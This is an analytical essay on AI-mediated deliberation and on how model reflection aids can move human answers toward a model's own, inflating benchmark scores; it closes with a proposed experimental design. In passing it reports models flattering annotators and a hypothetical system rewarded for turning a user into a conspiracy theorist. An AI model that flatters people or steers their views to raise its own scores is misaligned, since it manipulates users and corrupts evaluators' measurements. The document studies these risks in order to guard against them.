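*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a group of people find common ground, whereas a chatbot conversation has only one human participant. Participants write down their opinions on a political or social question. The model drafts a statement that the group might share, participants criticise it, and the model revises it.

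In the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. They preferred the model's statement in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The AI and human statements did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority's position. Discussions with the AI mediator reduced disagreement, unlike discussions without a mediator.

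An early commentary, Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, accepted the statistics but argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. In August 2026, Flechtner (2026) argued more specifically in *The Deliberative Deficit* that participants' approval shows that the model can write statements people like, but not that participants considered each other's views and reasoned their way to common ground. The model may just have found wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because the evidence fits either explanation.

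Flechtner would look for a different kind of change, using the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after deliberating, people rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, and take the gap between the two:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap)

Suppose two people's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8, but their policy rankings have a correlation of only 0.1. The gap is 0.7, which gives an index of −0.4. If the correlation between their rankings rises to 0.6 after they deliberate, the gap falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. The index doesn't reward agreement itself, so people who disagree about both the considerations and the policies can also score well if the two correlations are similarly low.

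Defenders of the Habermas Machine can fairly reply that Tessler and colleagues measured more than approval, and found that participants often changed their views and moved closer together. The comparison with unmediated groups also makes it unlikely that they converged only because researchers had asked them twice. Flechtner's evidence comes from 1,320 discussions among groups of five models, with no people. Even when the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by an average of only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in twelve human citizens' assemblies. This is a reason not to let models deliberate in people's place, but it is weak evidence about people who use a model as a mediator.

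These replies don't answer the main criticism, because people might also converge by adopting a well-written compromise that none of them had examined closely. Measuring the index in mediated human groups, as Flechtner suggests, would help but wouldn't settle the matter, since a persuasive model could raise the index by teaching everyone the same link between considerations and policies. Flechtner reports that earlier research found the index robust to group conformity and expert framing, but researchers would need to check separately whether it is robust to a model's framing.

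Flechtner accepts some uses of language models in deliberation, such as prompts that help individuals notice considerations they might have missed. In that role the model is a tool, and people still do the reasoning. But Flechtner thinks that users who try to argue with a model or convince it are treating it as a fellow reasoner, which current models are not fit to be. By this standard, a briefing is acceptable, a Socratic questioner may be, and a discussion partner is doubtful.

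That standard may be too strict. A person can test an argument against a chatbot without caring whether they convince it, much as a chess player can practise against a computer. The danger comes when people start to treat the model's agreement as evidence. Annotators in the study by Khadar and colleagues became much surer of their labels after conversations in which the model often told them they were right. A discussion partner for surveys should therefore probably never tell respondents that they have made a good point.

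## Scoring models against answers that models shaped

If a reflection aid moves people's answers towards the ones a model already gives, the model can get a better score without changing. Anyone who uses aided answers as reference answers therefore needs to know how much of the agreement between the model and the people existed before the aid.

### How influence raises a score

Suppose a person's unaided answer on a numerical scale is h and the model's answer is m. The influence weight λ is the fraction of the gap between them that closes because of the model's influence, so the aided answer is

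y = (1 − λ)h + λm

Researchers who score the model against the aided answer then measure this gap:

|m − y| = |m − (1 − λ)h − λm| = (1 − λ)|m − h|

If people rate their support for a policy at 50 out of 100 without help, the model's answer is 70 and λ is 0.2, their aided answer is 54. The measured gap is then 16 points instead of 20, although the model's answer is still 70. If the benchmark uses squared error, the error falls by 36%, because 0.8² is 0.64.

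Psychologists measure a closely related quantity, the *weight of advice*. They divide the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisors who seemed poor, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who seemed good. These figures are probably too high for a neutral aid, because people in these experiments see the advisor's estimate itself. An average weight of 0.3 could also mean either that everyone moved about 30% of the way or that three people in ten copied the advice and the rest ignored it.

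With yes-or-no questions, a model's score rises by one whole question each time its influence moves the majority to its answer. Suppose model A gives the same answer as the majority on 60 of 100 questions. Researchers then use A as the reflection aid, and the majority switches to A's answer on six of the other 40 questions, or 15%. If A loses none of the first 60, it now scores 66. This may not take much persuasion, because if 54% of people disagree with the model and one in ten of them switches, the majority then agrees with it.

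Model B also began at 60 but had no part in the aid. Its new score depends on how many of the six changed questions it answers the same way as A. If it matches A on all six, it rises to 66, and if it matches on none, it falls to 54. If it matches on three, it gains three points and loses three, and stays at 60. A model whose disagreements with people were unrelated to A's would match A on about 40% of the six and score about 59. The benchmark would then score A about seven points higher than that model, though both were equally close to people's unaided answers.

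A chatbot's influence can raise its score even if nobody changes position. People in Rahman and colleagues' experiment reused words from their own chatbot's replies, so a benchmark that scores models by how closely their written answers resemble people's would give that chatbot an advantage.

### Influence, or a better answer?

Model A's score of 66 may be fair. People may have changed their answers to the six questions because they learned a true figure that mattered to them, as with the question about foreign aid. If so, their unaided answers were a poor standard, and the old score of 60 was too low. If Model A persuaded them with a one-sided case, 60 was the fairer score. The two scores would be the same either way, so it is impossible to tell from them alone which happened.

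Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make a similar distinction in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict. A model can achieve a low error by fitting the world as it is, which they call learning, or by moving the world towards its predictions, which they call steering. The total error is the error under existing conditions plus the change in error caused by using the model. For model A, that is 40 disagreements minus six, or 34. The reduction of six is due to steering, but the sum doesn't show whether the steering benefited people.

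### Labels made with model suggestions

The closest direct evidence comes from annotation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect people's labels, and then used those labels to score the model. The experiment had 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York. They chose from 20 labels, including one for speakers who mentioned family and friends as an influence on a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. A further group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

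The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. GPT-4's labels averaged 0.47 against those of people who worked alone, and the same labels averaged 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's labels, also unchanged, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

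People working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81–87% of them, which removed roughly 70–80% of the disagreement about these labels. Marking the suggestions as AI-generated evidently made little difference. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form already highlighted them. People agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestion, although researchers usually treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliable labels.

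The suggestions also changed what the annotations seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without help, annotators found only four excerpts in which speakers based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. Annotators given GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, and the motive tied for second.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflated. That is probably right for much of the increase, but some of the suggestions may have been good, because someone with 20 labels to consider for every excerpt can easily overlook one that fits. No independent judges compared the two sets of labels, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's rise of 0.32 was inflation.

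Survey aids will usually have less influence than this because they don't put the model's answer next to the question. Leaving out the answer may not prevent influence entirely, though, since even the Socratic questioner in Khadar and colleagues' annotation study seemed to steer people towards one label.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), an older experiment, did use independent judges. It tested two pairs of programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, named Turbo and RBG after their parsers. Trained students produced three sets of reference answers for 360 sentences. For one set, a student analysed each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For each of the other two, students corrected the output of one pair. The table gives the percentage of words for which each pair correctly identified both the word it depends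 on and the grammatical relation between them.

| Reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own analyses | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs scored equally well on the students' own analyses, but each scored higher than the other on answers that began as its own output. Each program's score also rose slightly when the answers began as the other's output, as model B's does when it shares some of A's answers.

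Another student then compared the competing answers without knowing where they came from. When a reviewer had approved a grammatical relation that only one program proposed, the judges preferred the human version about 80% of the time. When both programs had proposed it, the judges were almost evenly split. So each program's advantage from its own output came largely from mistakes that reviewers had let through, while the gain the programs shared may have been partly justified. The newer experiment lacks this kind of evidence. Collecting it requires judges who can recognise a better answer, which would be harder for questions about assisted dying than for sentence grammar.

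### When aided answers train the next model

Developers could also train models on aided answers. Suppose a developer trains a new model to reproduce the aided answer exactly, then uses it as the next aid. In the earlier example, people start at 50, the first model answers 70 and the aided answer is 54, so the new model answers 54. If it briefs a fresh group who also start at 50, they move only to 50.8. With each round, the model's answer gets closer to the people's starting answer, and after a few rounds the original gap has almost gone.

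This good result depends on having a fresh group. If the same people return and have kept their new answer, they start at 54 and the model answers 54. The model gets a perfect score and nobody changes their answer again. Someone who saw only the later rounds could not tell that the first model had moved people's answers by four points.

The loop can also preserve an error that training introduces each time. Suppose every new model answers b points higher than its training data, perhaps because of the other text it learned from. Even with fresh people in every round, the model settles at

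m = h + b / (1 − λ)

With b at 4, the model's answer ends up five points above people's unaided answer when λ is 0.2 and eight points above when λ is 0.5. The measured gap is four points in both cases, so it misses more of the error when the model's influence is stronger.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed the general theory of such loops. It studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that the previous version helped to produce. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that retraining converges on such a model if the data change only modestly when the model changes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict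 the model.

A stable model may not have the lowest possible error, as one of the examples by Perdomo and colleagues shows. With numbers filled in, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every five that the forecast rises. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is then correct. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Similarly, a developer who trained a model to score well on answers people gave after using it could reward the model for making people more alike.

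Other tests may also miss the problem. Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can pass a demanding calibration test on outcomes it influenced and still have the largest possible error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Models trained on the resulting data picked up the instability in those preferences, but the standard measures did not visibly change.

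Whether such a loop improves the answers depends on what people do with the model's advice. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked 1,408 people to pack the most valuable set of objects within a limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People often improved on the suggestions but sometimes submitted something worse. From these results, the researchers estimated that retraining would level off at about 92% of the best possible value, which they could calculate only because the puzzle has a known best answer. They note that a company training a model on doctors' diagnoses can't tell whether the model is steadily improving or getting worse unless it checks the diagnoses separately. Answers to moral questions can't be checked this way.

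*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends the worry to whole populations. It proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn the reinforced beliefs, until a false belief becomes hard to dislodge. The paper offers a formal model and some early evidence from real use, but this is still a hypothesis.

For survey answers, the choice is partly which version of the person a developer should train on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100 but each later one at +100. A system trained to maximize the sum of his ratings over three or more steps would do best by converting him. Retraining it on his new preferences wouldn't help, because by then he would want conspiracy theories.

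Training on Bob's original preferences instead, which in a survey would mean the unaided answers, could lock in a mistake, such as the belief that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the federal budget. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Under one of the more cautious objectives, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person, before and after its influence, would consider it at least as good as having no system. Survey researchers could similarly ask people before and after the aid whether they approve of its influence, but this would probably rule out many useful aids along with the bad ones.

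### Using a different model as the aid

A simple remedy is to use one model as the aid and score a different one. This removes the direct advantage that Turbo and RBG each had on their own output, but it does less to correct for views that models share.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to human annotators and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On average, two models gave the same answer 91% of the time, and two annotators did so 88% of the time. The difference was much larger for the reasons they gave. In everyday cases, the average overlap in cited principles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Neutral aids influence people mainly through the considerations they raise, so a second company's model might direct respondents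 to the same principles as the first even if it recommended nothing.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is inevitable because surprising events mislead every forecaster, but Spiro puts the usual figure for people at only 0.1–0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes, so the remedy may become weaker as models improve. Models can also cause similar shifts, as the six in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment and the three in Rahman and colleagues' did.

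Briefing people with a different model from the one being scored helps more on questions where models disagree. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. Their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, partly because these were selected as the scenarios on which at least one model disagreed. Help from another model would be reasonably independent of the scored model on those 21, but on the 79, any of the five might lead people to the shared verdict, which would raise all five models' scores.

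Researchers can therefore improve this remedy by recording the models' answers first and choosing an aid that often disagrees with the model they want to score. They would still need another check for questions on which every model agrees.

### Estimating λ by random assignment

Random assignment to different aids can show how much people's answers depend on which model they talked to. Suppose people who had no aid average 45 out of 100 on some question. Those who talked to A average 56, and those who talked to B average 50. A's own answer is 70 and B's is 40. Both groups had time to think, and both probably heard the basic facts, so these effects should cancel out when we compare the groups:

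λ = (56 − 50) / (70 − 40) = 0.2

For A's group alone, the weight-of-advice formula gives (56 − 45) / (70 − 45) = 0.44. Much of the group's rise from 45 to 56 evidently had little to do with A's answer, because B's group also moved up, away from B's answer of 40.

The measured gap between A and the respondents would be 25 points without an aid, 20 after talking to B and 14 after talking to A. The six-point difference between the two aids is an advantage A gets from being the aid. The five-point drop after talking to B may reflect what people learned, or a lean that both models have in conversation. Comparing the aids can't distinguish between these explanations, because the subtraction removes any effect the aids share.

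The method also assumes that a model pulls people towards the answer it would give in a survey, which may not be true. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that the attitudes a model expresses when researchers question it alone may not carry over to its advice in conversation. A λ estimate near zero could therefore mean that the model had little influence, or that it pulled people in a direction its survey answer doesn't reveal. Researchers should report the averages for each group as well as λ.

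An estimate of λ is better used as a warning about the score than as a way to correct it. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − λ would give the original gap, which in the first example of this section is 16 / 0.8 = 20. But an unaided group would have shown that gap directly, and the correction discards anything people learned from the aid.

### Opposed aids

Researchers can test how easily people's answers move by giving one group the best case for a policy and another the best case against it. A model's score against these answers means more if the two groups still answer similarly. If they differ as much as Lyu and colleagues' two groups did, no single set of aided answers is a safe standard, and the researchers could score the model against each group and report the range.

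The range may be too wide, because real aids needn't be one-sided. Letting everyone hear both cases, in random order, comes closer to reflection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested something similar on questions with two possible answers. Participants tended to move towards a model's guess, though less so when it was wrong. Showing them the model's arguments for both answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it did on questions where the model's guess was wrong. Presenting arguments for both sides may therefore be most useful as protection against a model's mistakes.

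This protection depends on the model arguing both cases equally well, which GPT-4o did not seem to do in Frantzi and colleagues' voice study.

### No aid, or a human one

Every design needs a group that receives no aid, because only this group's answers show how well the model matched people before they were aided. Comparing aided people with this group also fits Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence as a difference from how people's preferences would have developed without the system.

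Including a group advised by people shows whether participants move towards the model's answers even without a model's advice. If they do, the model's higher score looks more deserved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* offers a template in which participants received advice from a model, a person or nobody before deciding on a donation. Final donations did not differ between the three groups. Participants also considered advisors who agreed with them less manipulative, which is another reason to compare people's answers as well as asking whether the advisor seemed fair.

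Human advisors have drawbacks too. Only 64% of the people who received human advice in that experiment believed they were talking to a human. Advisors can also favor one side, and they may now consult a chatbot themselves. A human-written briefing reviewed by people on both sides costs less than live advisors and still gives researchers informed answers that the scored models did not directly influence.

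### Known answers and delayed answers

Questions with known answers help separate learning from deference, because people who defer to a model will follow it even when it is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that contained known errors, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the errors in place. Bonuses for the top performers made little difference.

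Spiro used known outcomes to examine whether forecasters' predictions had moved towards those of language models after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, the crowd's forecasts shifted in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro accounted for this, the remaining shift towards the models was small and not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't rule out influence from the models. Its method is still useful, because the raw correlation alone would have looked like influence.

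The main limitation of this check is that people may defer to a model to a different degree on values than on facts. It may also be hard to find factual questions that a capable model gets wrong. Those questions are likely to be obscure, and people have more reason to trust a model on obscure facts than on their own values.

Delaying the question removes influence that fades quickly. If λ is 0.2 right after the aid and people retain 25% of the change, λ falls to 0.05 by the time of the delayed question, and researchers would measure a 20-point gap as 19 points instead of 16. A delay helps less when the slant lasts, as it did in Velez and colleagues' social media test, and people may forget useful facts during the delay.

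### A sample design

The following design would let researchers score two models, A and B, on eight policy or moral topics. Each topic has five opinion questions, which respondents answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and two factual questions with known answers.

1. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers fix the versions of both models and record their answers to every question several times. They include some factual questions that one of the models gets wrong.
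2. People with opposing views review the questions, a human-written briefing on each topic, and sample conversations with both models.
3. The researchers recruit 6,400 people and assign each of them at random to one topic and one of four groups: an unrelated task, the human-written briefing, a discussion with A or a discussion with B. The two models get the same instructions.
4. Half of each group answers the questions straight afterwards, and the other half answers them two weeks later. Nobody answers twice.
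5. The researchers score both models against every group, and report how many people dropped out of each.

Opposed aids would require more groups. Researchers could save them for the topics on which the A and B groups disagree most.

The table lists the results they should report.

| Result | Use |
|---|---|
| Each model's score against unaided answers | Shows how well it matches people without preparation |
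| Its score after the human-written briefing | The fairest basis for ranking the models |
| Its score after the other model's aid | Shows any further gain, including one from views the models share |
| Its score after its own aid | Shows the advantage of being the aid; unsuitable for ranking |
| λ, with a margin of error | Shows how far answers depend on which model people talked to |
| How often people adopt a model's wrong answer | Gives a rough measure of deference |
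| The same results after two weeks | Show how much of the change lasts |

With 6,400 people, about 100 in each group would answer any given question at each time. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the models' answers typically differ by 20, the researchers could estimate λ to within about 0.05. If the models typically differ by only five points, the margin grows to about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.2 would be consistent with values from about 0 to 0.4. Both margins would be somewhat wider in practice, because one person's answers to related questions tend to be correlated.

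The human-briefing score is an imperfect standard because the briefing's writers and reviewers may have missed something a model would have mentioned. If a model scores much better after the other model's aid than after the briefing, researchers should read the conversations to see whether people learned an important fact or heard a one-sided case. If each model outscores the other only after its own aid, researchers should report a tie.
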